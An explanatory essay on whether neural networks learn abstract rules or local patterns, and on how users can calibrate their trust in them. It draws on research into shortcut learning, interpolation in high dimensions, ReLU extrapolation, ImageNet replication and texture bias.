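# Do machine-learning systems learn abstract rules, and can people know when to trust them?

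## The two questions and the terms they need

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. Engineers collect pictures, texts or measurements together with the right answers, instead of writing out the steps, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers come close to those. Much of today's software for recognising images and handling language is built this way. Two questions remain open about any such program. The first is whether it has learned a rule that holds everywhere or only patterns that hold in its examples. The second is whether its users can tell how far to trust it on a new case.

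In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) gave a program pictures of two objects and had it answer "same" or "different". They used 1,600 objects of a single type, for example closed squiggles that a computer draws at random. Each picture showed two objects in random positions on a white background, and the pair counted as the same only if the objects matched pixel for pixel. The program trained on pairs from 1,200 of the objects. They used another 300 objects to choose the training settings, and the last 100 appeared only in the test.

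A program that gets the training pairs right may do so by comparing the two shapes, whatever they are. Or it may have stored roughly what each training picture looks like and which answer went with it. Nobody could tell which from its answers on the training pictures. There are also strategies in between. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, suggested that the networks of that time learn filters that subtract one region of the picture from another, and that the remainder determines the answer. Such a filter works for any shape, but the network needs a separate one for every arrangement of the two shapes in the picture, so it has only partly learned sameness.

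An abstract rule is a relation that holds regardless of which objects fill it. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2020) includes a puzzle that illustrates this. The solver sees a source pair of objects and must find, among other pairs, the one with the same relation. If the two source objects are identical, the right choice is the other pair of identical objects, even if they look nothing like the source objects.

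### How an image classifier learns, and how engineers test it

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. It receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, so a grey picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high becomes a list of 784 numbers. A neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, is a long formula that turns this list into a score for each category. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare to knobs. A typical network of that time could have hundreds of millions of weights.

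Training sets the knobs. The procedure runs a handful of labelled pictures through the formula and measures the error, that is, the distance between the scores that came out and the scores that should have come out. For every weight it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. Then it moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, takes the next handful of pictures, and carries on until the average error stops falling. The philosopher David Freeborn sets out the task in symbols: Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes θ for all the weights together and f_θ for the function that they define. Given n training pictures x₁ … xₙ with right answers y₁ … yₙ, training looks for a θ that makes this average small:

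(1/n) · Σ error( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

That expression contains no term for sameness or for cats. Any setting of the weights that gives a low average error on the pictures in the sum is acceptable, whatever output it produces for other pictures.

Engineers score a network on labelled pictures that they kept out of its training, called the held-out test set. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, by the AI researcher François Chollet, recommends keeping back a further set for design choices such as the number of layers. Each time an engineer adjusts the design after looking at a score, a little information about the scored pictures leaks into the network. After many rounds, the score overstates how well the network would do on new pictures. The test set should therefore stay unused until the design is final.

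A good score on an untouched test set rules out plain memorising, but it is weak evidence of how a network will handle other kinds of input. Engineers usually get their test set by splitting one collection at random, so the training and test pictures come from the same population of cases, called the training distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that, to score well on average, a network needs a function that is roughly correct on the part of the input space where most of the probability lies. If the collection consists of squiggles on white backgrounds, that part contains only such squiggles, and 99 per cent accuracy on them is very little evidence of how the network would handle photographs of shoes.

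Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of how this goes wrong, in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Test pictures from the same source cannot separate these rules, because all three give the right answer on them. An out-of-distribution test, one whose cases differ systematically from the training distribution, can separate them. When the test pictures broke the link between position and category, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had relied on position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned the position rule, so the rule a network learns depends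 on its design as well as its data.

Position was a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer. Nothing in the training pictures makes shape right and position wrong; people make that judgement. Shortcuts also arise in ordinary data. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow" in any ordinary collection of photographs, and a larger collection of the same sort may not fix this.

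Psychologists ran into this problem much earlier. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from a fellow scientist about rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour. Rats see colour poorly, and these were smelling the paint instead. Their performance (their score on the test) was real, but they lacked the competence (the general ability) that the experimenters wanted to measure.

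### A ladder of generalisation

A system generalises when it gives correct answers on cases outside its training examples. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes four degrees of generalisation: none, local, broad and extreme. A finer scale is more useful for images.

1. Memorised pictures. The system is right only on what it trained on. *Deep Learning with Python* has a neat demonstration. Shuffle the labels in a collection of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 4 may carry the label 7, and a network will still drive its training error down. On held-back pictures it does not improve at all, since there is nothing general to learn.

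2. New pictures of the same kind. A classifier trains on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs, all 150 by 150 pixels, and then sorts others like them. In the same-different task, this is the step from familiar squiggles to unfamiliar ones.

3. Changed conditions. The question stays as it was and something else about the picture shifts. The cow stands on a beach. Or the two shapes turn from closed curves into arrows, as in a test that *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes.

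4. New combinations of known parts, or compositional generalisation. A network has trained on red triangles and blue circles, and now a blue triangle comes up. Each part is familiar, but the whole is not.

5. A new rule from a few examples. The puzzles in *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) use 40 rules, such as "constant shape": three panels in a row show the same shape while its number or position varies. For one test the researchers kept five rules out of training. The network sees a row that follows one of these five and must choose, from two candidates, the one that follows it too.

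The same picture can have different places on the ladder, depending on the training set. A cow on a beach is a changed condition for a network trained only on pictures of pastures, but a familiar case for one trained on a vast collection of holiday photographs. The larger the training set, the harder it is to be confident that a test case is new. Tartaglini and colleagues had to take this into account because many of their networks had already trained on large collections of photographs before being shown any squiggles.

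The upper steps also overlap. Every rule in the row puzzles joins a relation ("constant") to an attribute ("shape"), so a held-out rule may just be a new pairing of a familiar relation with a familiar attribute, which is the fourth step rather than the fifth. Success with held-out rules can still rank low on Chollet's scale. He calls generalisation local when a system succeeds on new points from a known distribution, including disturbances that its designers expected. Broad generalisation means coping with situations that the designers could not have foreseen, across a field of activity such as driving or housework. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) grades its tests by how many rules it holds out and which ones. It classes its levels L0 to L2 as local and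 calls L3 a small move towards broad generalisation. So a claim that a system "generalises" means little unless we know which step it refers to.

### Opacity and trust

Suppose a user has watched the same-different program get 99 squiggle pairs out of 100 right, and the next picture shows photographs of two keys. If the program compares whatever two objects it receives, the user should expect it to do about as well as before. If it succeeded because it was familiar with squiggles, the user should expect it to do about as well as a coin toss. Both explanations fit the record so far, so the user would have to see the program's mechanism to know which is right, and usually the user can't. This is why the question about rules and the question about trust are connected.

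We get around the difficulty when we judge people, mostly without noticing. Chollet uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can expect the same person to learn other things. This inference doesn't hold for a chess program, which acquired its skill in a different way. Anyone who judges software as they judge people will tend to read too much into a good score.

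Opacity is the condition in which a person cannot tell how or why a system reaches its outputs. It differs from secrecy, because someone can read every weight in a network and still not understand how it works. LeCun and colleagues stress that a deep network bases its scores on features that a general-purpose procedure finds in the data, not on features designed by engineers. The makers therefore know how they trained a network but may still not know whether it relies on shape or position. Opacity also depends on the observer. A specialist with time and tools may find out things about a network that a doctor or driver who depends on it could not.

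Users need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Matching the system's average reliability is not enough. Suppose half of a user's pictures are squiggles, on which the program is always right, and half are photographs, on which it guesses and is right half the time. The program is then right 75 per cent of the time overall. A user who is 75 per cent confident in every answer matches that average but is too doubtful of the answers on squiggles and too confident in those on photographs. The first error leads to under-reliance, which is rejecting right answers, and the second to over-reliance, which is accepting wrong ones.

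In practice, the answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A system with no general rule may deserve full trust within its limits, provided that somebody knows them. Freeborn remarks that even a lookup table can be valuable in a narrow enough domain. Conversely, a network may have learned the rule, but a user who cannot tell whether it has is still right to hesitate before relying on it.

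### Where researchers disagree

There are two main camps on whether networks learn general rules. One holds that they mostly fit patterns locally. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes deep-learning models as big curves fitted to data, which are good at interpolation (filling in between known examples) but fail on cases that aren't close to any of those examples. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued along similar lines in 2018. Chollet is criticising networks whose weights stay frozen after training, and since late 2024 he has made an exception for systems that search for a solution or keep learning while they work on the problem. The other camp holds that scale and training do yield general rules. As Freeborn summarises it, this camp points to the many tasks that models solve without explicit training on them. Wilson (2025), in *Position: Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious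 or Different*, argues that fitting need not mean memorising, because a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still have a soft preference for simpler solutions that agree with the data. A post on the blog infinitefaculty, *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, adds that networks tend to learn structure shared by many tasks before structure specific to one, and that a network can memorise some of its examples without generalising any worse.

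Both camps can accept that networks are curve fitters. Freeborn, who credits them with a real but fragmented understanding, agrees that taken literally they are sophisticated curve fitters. The dispute is over whether the curve can match the rule, given enough varied examples, or only approximate it in the region that the examples cover. The edge of that region is also in dispute, since the convex hull of the training points (the smallest convex region that contains them all) is only one way to define it.

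## What theory says about interpolation, extrapolation and learning a rule

### The convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation using the convex hull of the training data. If each picture is a point with one coordinate per pixel, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, where the weights are zero or positive and add up to one. For two points the hull is the segment between them, and for three it is the triangle they form. A network interpolates on a new picture if the picture lies in the hull, and extrapolates if it lies outside. Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 coordinates, a new picture almost never lies in the hull, which contradicts the usual view that networks interpolate.

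A small calculation shows why. If the training data contain 99 independent values of a single quantity, a new value from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls outside the training range with probability 2/100. If each point instead has 100 independent coordinates, the new point is within the training range on all of them with probability 0.98^100, about 13 per cent. A point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, and an average always lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it. A point in the hull must therefore be within range on every coordinate, so the chance of landing there is at most about 13 per cent. With 1,000 coordinates, it is at most about 2 in a billion.

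More data soon repairs this particular bound: about 2,900 training points bring it back up to one half. But the ranges only mark out a box, and the hull is a tiny part of that box. For the hull itself, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As they print it, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N training points tends, as d grows, to

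1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d.

The first half of this is wrong. Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, uses the known bound that N points in a d-dimensional ball enclose at most N/2^d of its volume. In 100 dimensions the printed threshold is about 11 trillion points, which would enclose less than one part in 10^17 of the ball. That threshold seems to be for how many points one can draw before some of them land inside the hull of the others. The threshold for a new point to land inside the hull is roughly d^(d/2) points, or 10^100 in 100 dimensions, according to a result that Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) report in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*. For a solid cube it is about 2.139^d, or 10^33 points. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because the correct numbers are even further out of reach.

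Neighbouring pixels in real pictures resemble each other, but this helps less than one might expect. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data. This is true even if the data lie on a curve that winds through many dimensions, where a single number is enough to say where a point lies. They then tested three standard picture collections, keeping only some of the pixels. As they kept more, the share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially, and it was negligible long before they reached the full picture. The features that a trained network computes from a picture behaved in much the same way. When they picked 10 of one network's 512 features at random, 90 per cent of the test pictures from the ImageNet collection lay in the hull. With 30 features, 1 per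 cent did.

They concluded that the networks in use extrapolate all the time, so extrapolation in this sense is no sign of trouble. It is equally reasonable to conclude that the hull is a poor way to define extrapolation.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, took something like the second view. His example uses two nerve cells, each of which responds most strongly to its own preferred value of some quantity. A model is trained on two values of that quantity and tested on values that lie between them on the quantity's own scale. When one cell's responses are plotted against the other's, however, the test values follow a curve. The hull of the two training points is the straight segment between the ends of that curve, so all the test points fall outside it.

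He therefore looked for the hidden scale in real networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. The last layer before the output had 128 units. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then rebuild them, and he fed the rebuilt numbers to the classifier. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, most test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures, which was not the case in the original 128-unit layer.

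Pictures easily fall inside the hull in so few dimensions, as the 90 per cent figure for ten features suggests. It is more interesting that so few numbers are enough to classify the pictures, and that better networks needed fewer. Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being inside the hull matters. With 16 numbers, about half of the test pictures fell inside it, so he could compare them with the rest. The distance to the nearest training picture predicted whether the network was right, and hull membership added little that was consistent across networks. The networks usually classified a picture correctly if it was close to a training example, even if it was just outside the hull, but pictures inside the hull were at risk of being misclassified if they were far from any example. His networks were small, and large ones may need a different number of dimensions.

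Whether a network "only interpolates" depends on the space in question. The claim is false in pixel space, if interpolating means staying inside the convex hull of the training data. It is roughly true in the space of the network's own compressed features, for test pictures from the training distribution. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and that networks do badly on cases outside the lower-dimensional surface on which the natural data lie.

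Even the true version of the slogan is compatible with the network having a rule. Suppose the same-different program had found a feature that is zero for identical shapes and grows as they differ. A pair of keys would then fall among the training squiggles on that feature, and the program would use an abstract rule to interpolate to the right answer. The slogan still serves as a warning, because a network does well on cases that fall near the right training cases in its learned features, and an unfamiliar case may not fall near them. Both studies drew their test pictures from the training distribution, so neither measured how often unfamiliar cases fall elsewhere.

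### Why the examples cannot settle the rule

Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones. On the number line this is a failure of interpolation, since 7 lies between 6 and 8. The failure makes more sense if the network receives numbers in binary, because every even number then ends in 0 and no training example shows what to do when the last digit is 1.

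*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with photographs. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using training pictures whose top-left pixel happens to be red, and is then given a picture in which that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network may have learned x, or it may have learned "x XOR y", which agrees with x when the pixel is red and gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. A network can represent one rule nearly as easily as the other, and both fit all the training pictures perfectly, so adding more pictures with a red pixel would not distinguish them.

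They trace the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 invented the colour "grue", which in their version means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every green emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. People who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find green needlessly complicated, just as we find grue, because they would have to define green as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

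The answer that Aaronson and colleagues give is to prefer sparse rules, which depend on as few features of the input as possible. "Green" needs only the kind of stone, and "grue" needs the date as well. They prove a theorem about this. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of the n features, and the learner picks any rule that also uses at most k and fits all its training examples. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors, about

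(v + k · log n) / ε

examples are enough to keep the error below ε with high probability, where v measures how flexible the permitted rules are once the k features have been chosen. The error stays below ε out of distribution too, on one condition: the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses must be distributed as they were in training. All other features may change in any way whatever. The proof is short. Whether the two rules agree on a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, so if those features keep their distribution, the rate of disagreement stays the same. An extended version allows the distributions to differ somewhat, at the price of more examples.

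This settles the yellow-pixel case only if we accept "cat or dog" as a single feature. A learner that may use only one feature must choose x. If it may use two, x XOR y also fits the training data, and the theorem offers no guarantee for it, because the pixel has changed. In an actual photograph, being a cat is a complicated function of thousands of pixels, and adding one more pixel makes the rule barely less sparse. Goodman's objection was about this choice of basic features. Aaronson and colleagues soften it with a second version of the theorem, in which a rule may depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, so the choice of axes no longer matters. But they still assume that the world comes divided into suitable features. They also don't show that training neural networks favours sparse rules, and they leave the search for algorithms open.

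Their experiment with census data is worth having all the same. They trained a simple classifier on 2024 data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on Texas. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of 711 columns of data it used:

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
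| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A held-out test in California could not have distinguished the classifier with 102 columns from the one with 702, but in Texas they differ by nine points. Aaronson and colleagues call this only an association. They compared the two states one column at a time, whereas the theorem requires the columns to match jointly.

A related puzzle concerns what a rule is in the first place. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take it from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine someone who has never added a number of 57 or more. Asked for 68 plus 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" the person may always have meant "quus":

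x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus, and quus gives 5 as the answer. Goodman's riddle is about which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke asked what fact makes it true that someone was following one rule and not the other, and he argued that past use contains no such fact.

This argument applies to people as well, so it doesn't identify a problem specific to networks. Kripke's answer was that a community corrects members who apply a rule wrongly, but Barman and colleagues point out that a model facing a fixed test gets no such correction. Unlike Kripke's speaker, a trained network has weights that can be read and that determine its output for every input it can accept, so there is a fact about which function it computes. Still, as the argument claims, a finite list of test results doesn't reveal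 which function that is.

The evidence therefore has to come from experiments. Barman and colleagues further trained several language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, on sums of numbers with up to a certain number of digits, then tested them on longer numbers. A small Llama model trained on up to 15 digits got 94 per cent of such sums completely right, but only 0.1 per cent with 16 or 17 digits and none with 18 or 19. This looks a good deal like quus, which matches addition only for numbers below a certain size.

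A small Qwen model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits failed completely on longer ones, as the Llama model had. When the researchers labelled each digit with its column, the model got 73 per cent right with one or two extra digits and 34 per cent with three or four. The labels contain no procedure for carrying. They only made one way of continuing from the examples easier to learn than others, as sparsity does in the work of Aaronson and colleagues.

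In another test the models were given the rule for addition, which is to add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, drop those digits and repeat. Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. The largest Qwen model in the test went from 90 per cent at 5 digits to 39 per cent at 35. Barman and colleagues take this as a sign that models have not mastered recursion, but I would first want to rule out occasional slips. If slips were equally likely at every digit, a model that got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right would get 0.9^7, or 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right, which is not far from 39. This explanation fits the 70-billion-weight Llama model less well, because its accuracy fell from 82 per cent to zero, and steady slips would have left it at about 25. The Qwen model's score at five digits is also doubtful evidence that it followed the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct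 sums came with correct intermediate steps, so it must often have reached the sum in some other way.

All these models are open, date from 2025 or earlier, and were working without tools. They are well behind the best models of late 2026. The results show that a model can be highly accurate within its training range and fail completely just beyond it, but they do not show where today's strongest systems fail, or that no network can learn to add.

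### Far from the data, a ReLU network is a straight line

If the data leave many rules open, the design of the network helps to decide among them. The effect is easiest to see with one input and one common design. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), so it outputs zero for negative z and z itself otherwise. A network with one layer of such units computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

Each unit contributes a straight line with a single kink. The sum is a chain of straight pieces, and beyond the last kink it is one straight line. With more inputs, the pieces become flat facets, and the function still eventually becomes linear in every direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that ReLU networks trained in the usual way become linear quickly along any direction from the origin. Such a network could in principle keep some kinks far outside the data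 to follow a curve there, but training doesn't reward this.

Suppose the network is trained to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3. Inside that range, it approximates the parabola with short straight segments and fits it well. The parabola's slope at x = 3 is 6, so beyond that point the network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. It returns about 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and about 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100. The error is about (x − 3)², which grows without limit.

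More data from the same range doesn't help outside it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted this parabola with networks of 12 units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The largest error inside the range fell from 0.40 to 0.05 because the extra data put the networks' kinks in better places, while the number of kinks in use hardly rose.

Other units fail in other ways. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, and a network built from them flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A single GELU unit, a type common in language models, grows on one side and goes flat on the other. The trained GELU network grew on both sides because it contained units that grow in each direction, but at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

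The same kind of ReLU network succeeds when the target is |x| instead of x². The function |x| consists of two straight pieces that meet in a kink at zero. If zero lies within the training range, the network can learn both pieces, and extending them gives the correct values at any distance. Rocha and colleagues derive two conditions from this. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the training data must cover all of the target's kinks. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth function with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

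The outputs of image classifiers seldom grow without limit like this, because the final step turns the scores into probabilities. Kang and others, cited by Rocha and colleagues, found that networks with many inputs tend towards a constant answer as the inputs become less familiar. This is the answer that would have given the lowest average error in training if the network had ignored its input. A user may find this drift harder to notice than an absurd number.

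### Does a network have to be exact?

Rocha and colleagues draw a general criterion from these cases, under which a system generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Even a close approximation fitted to the data doesn't qualify. The computation must be exact, but its output need not be yes or no, since a program that correctly calculates a probability from given probabilities is also exact. Rounding a network's output to yes or no does not make the network exact.

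Good evidence supports their view. The criterion predicts the contrast between x² and |x|, which neither more data nor more units would explain. They also cite a system by Evans and Grefenstette that uses gradual, network-style training to search for a logic program, then discards the network and keeps the program. After training on the integers from 0 to 6, the program worked on integers of any size. The criterion also helps to explain why long chains of reasoning are fragile. An exact step adds no error. If every step can double the error it receives, an error of 0.0001 can grow to more than 100 in twenty steps.

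The criterion is too strong, though, as a general claim about getting right answers. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues supplies counterexamples. Suppose a classifier has learned only approximately what distinguishes cats from dogs. It labels 98 per cent of pictures correctly, and its output does not depend on the top-left pixel. If we turn that pixel yellow in every test picture and change nothing else, the classifier is still right on 98 per cent, even though the test is out of distribution because no training picture had a yellow pixel there.

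The ReLU network fitted to x² gives another example when it is used to decide whether x² is greater than 4. Beyond x = 3, its estimate of 6x − 9 falls further and further below x² but stays above 4, so the answer is right at any distance. The only mistakes occur very close to 2 and −2, inside the training range. For a classifier, it is often enough that errors don't move the estimate across the boundary between categories.

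Some of Rocha and colleagues' own examples fit the criterion only loosely. One is GraIL, a network that predicts missing links in a web of facts. It works on people and places that were not in its training data, because its designers left each item's identity out of its input, yet it scores the links with a fitted approximation. Rocha and colleagues describe its success as graded and say that it still can't generalise exactly. Another partial success is the Qwen model with column labels, which got a third of the much longer sums right. A choice between exact and inexact doesn't account for either result.

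They reply that the criterion is not about accuracy, and that refuting it would take a continuous system without a threshold that agreed exactly with the target under a shift chosen by an adversary. But such a system would, for all practical purposes, be computing the target function, so they could count it as exact. Read that way, the criterion is close to true by definition, and a user can no longer use it to judge whether a given classifier will be good enough on next year's pictures.

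A narrower rule in the same paper is more useful. An output is subject to the limits of every fitted part on the path from the input to that output, and of no other part. Suppose a network receives only an object's distance from the centre of a picture, never its direction. Rotating the picture by any angle leaves the answer exactly the same, even if all the training pictures were upright. If the object is further out than it ever was in training, the answer is unreliable, because it depends on how the network happens to continue its curve. The theorem about sparse rules and the exactness criterion both imply that a network can withstand any change in information it ignores, provided that the right answer doesn't depend on that information either.

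When the inputs change in ways the network does use, whether it still gives correct answers depends on the form of the function it learned, which people can't tell from a test score. An engineer can find the form by examining the design if it comes from a deliberate restriction, such as the missing direction. But if training produced the rule, as in the small networks that learn modular addition, someone has to analyze the trained weights.

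## Experiments with altered and unfamiliar photographs

Researchers can often learn something about a network's rule faster by altering its test pictures than by analysing its trained weights. As in the test with stars and moons, they change one thing, such as the background, and take a large drop in accuracy as a sign that the network relied on it. This reasoning holds only if nothing else changed, which is hard to ensure with photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this difficulty in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, where they tried to keep everything the same.

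### ImageNet, collected twice

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers measured much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s by accuracy on its test pictures. Recht and colleagues made a second test set of 10,000 pictures by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and hired online workers to check them using the original instructions. The networks of the time were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

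They split the drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

The sampling gap is luck, and with 10,000 pictures luck moves a score by only about one point. The adaptivity gap comes from years of tuning networks against the same test pictures, which is the leak that Chollet's textbook warns about. If tuning were the main cause, the later networks should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest history of tuning behind them. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the ImageNet networks,

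new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so a point gained on the old test was worth a little more than a point on the new one. That leaves the distribution gap: the new pictures were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the old scores came back almost exactly. Small choices about which photographs to keep can therefore move a score by ten points, and any experiment that collects new photographs has to allow for a loss of this kind.

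For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had people photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions about where to put the object, how to turn it and what angle to photograph it from. The resulting 50,000 pictures show 313 kinds of object, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, leading networks from 2012 to 2018 did 40 to 45 per cent worse than on ImageNet, although the pictures were easier in other ways, since most objects were centred and unobstructed. The networks had evidently relied on the usual backgrounds, poses and camera angles. It is hard to tell from the overall figure how much they relied on each, because all three changed at once, and some of the drop may have come simply from testing on a new set of photographs.

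### Texture and shape

Another approach is to build pictures in which two cues disagree. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, so that a cat, for example, gets the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories and gave them to people and to four networks. Their measure, the shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

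shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 22.1 per cent, and the other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. The formula excludes answers that match neither cue, which were common because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The training data explained much of the difference. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose to 81 per cent. They also tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. After training on ordinary ImageNet, the network had the right category among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 10 per cent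 on the repainted version. A network can therefore score well on ordinary ImageNet using only small patches of texture.

Later researchers have criticized the pictures behind these results. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat, which gives texture more area than shape, and that people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples of supposed textures that contain pieces of outline. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by about as much as training on repainted pictures raises it on the standard test. Some of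 the apparent improvement in recognizing shape from that training may therefore have come from ignoring backgrounds.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the squares, smoothed away its texture, or removed its colour. People and networks then sorted the same pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy each kept.

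| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

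Shuffling, which leaves texture intact, hurt the old ResNet-50 more than smoothing did. A network that depended mainly on texture should have shown the opposite pattern. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the old ResNet-50 relied on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. The two ResNet-50 rows show how much training matters, since both networks have the same design and 25.6 million weights. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that modern training often includes pictures with pieces blanked out, which resemble shuffled ones, so part of the newer network's improvement may come from familiarity.

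People use overall shape to recognize objects, yet the table shows that they lost almost no accuracy when the photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled. One intact piece, such as a dog's head, is often enough to identify the object. A small drop in accuracy therefore means that the solver can manage without a cue, but it may still use that cue when it is available. Pictures with conflicting cues test which cue the solver follows when both are present. A network could follow texture in those pictures and still manage fairly well without it, so the two experiments contradict each other less than their titles do.

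By either measure, the gap between networks and people has narrowed. Burgert and colleagues cite several studies in which newer designs and models trained with captions showed less texture bias, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar improvement from training that imitates the development of human sight. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite photographs, it did depend heavily on texture, but this is reasonable because a field can have any outline.

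### Were the sketches new to CLIP?

OpenAI released CLIP, the model closest to people in three of the table's four columns, in 2021. It has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose numbers best match the picture's. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures, and other researchers later trained open versions on LAION-400M, a public collection from the web.

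CLIP was far better than ImageNet networks at recognising images in unfamiliar styles, such as the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set. But CLIP's training images came from the web, which has many drawings, so the style may not have been unfamiliar to it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-copies of 3.1 per cent of the test sketches in LAION-400M, against 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was right on up to 69 per cent of the sketches that had a near-copy in its training data, and on 35 per cent of those with nothing similar there.

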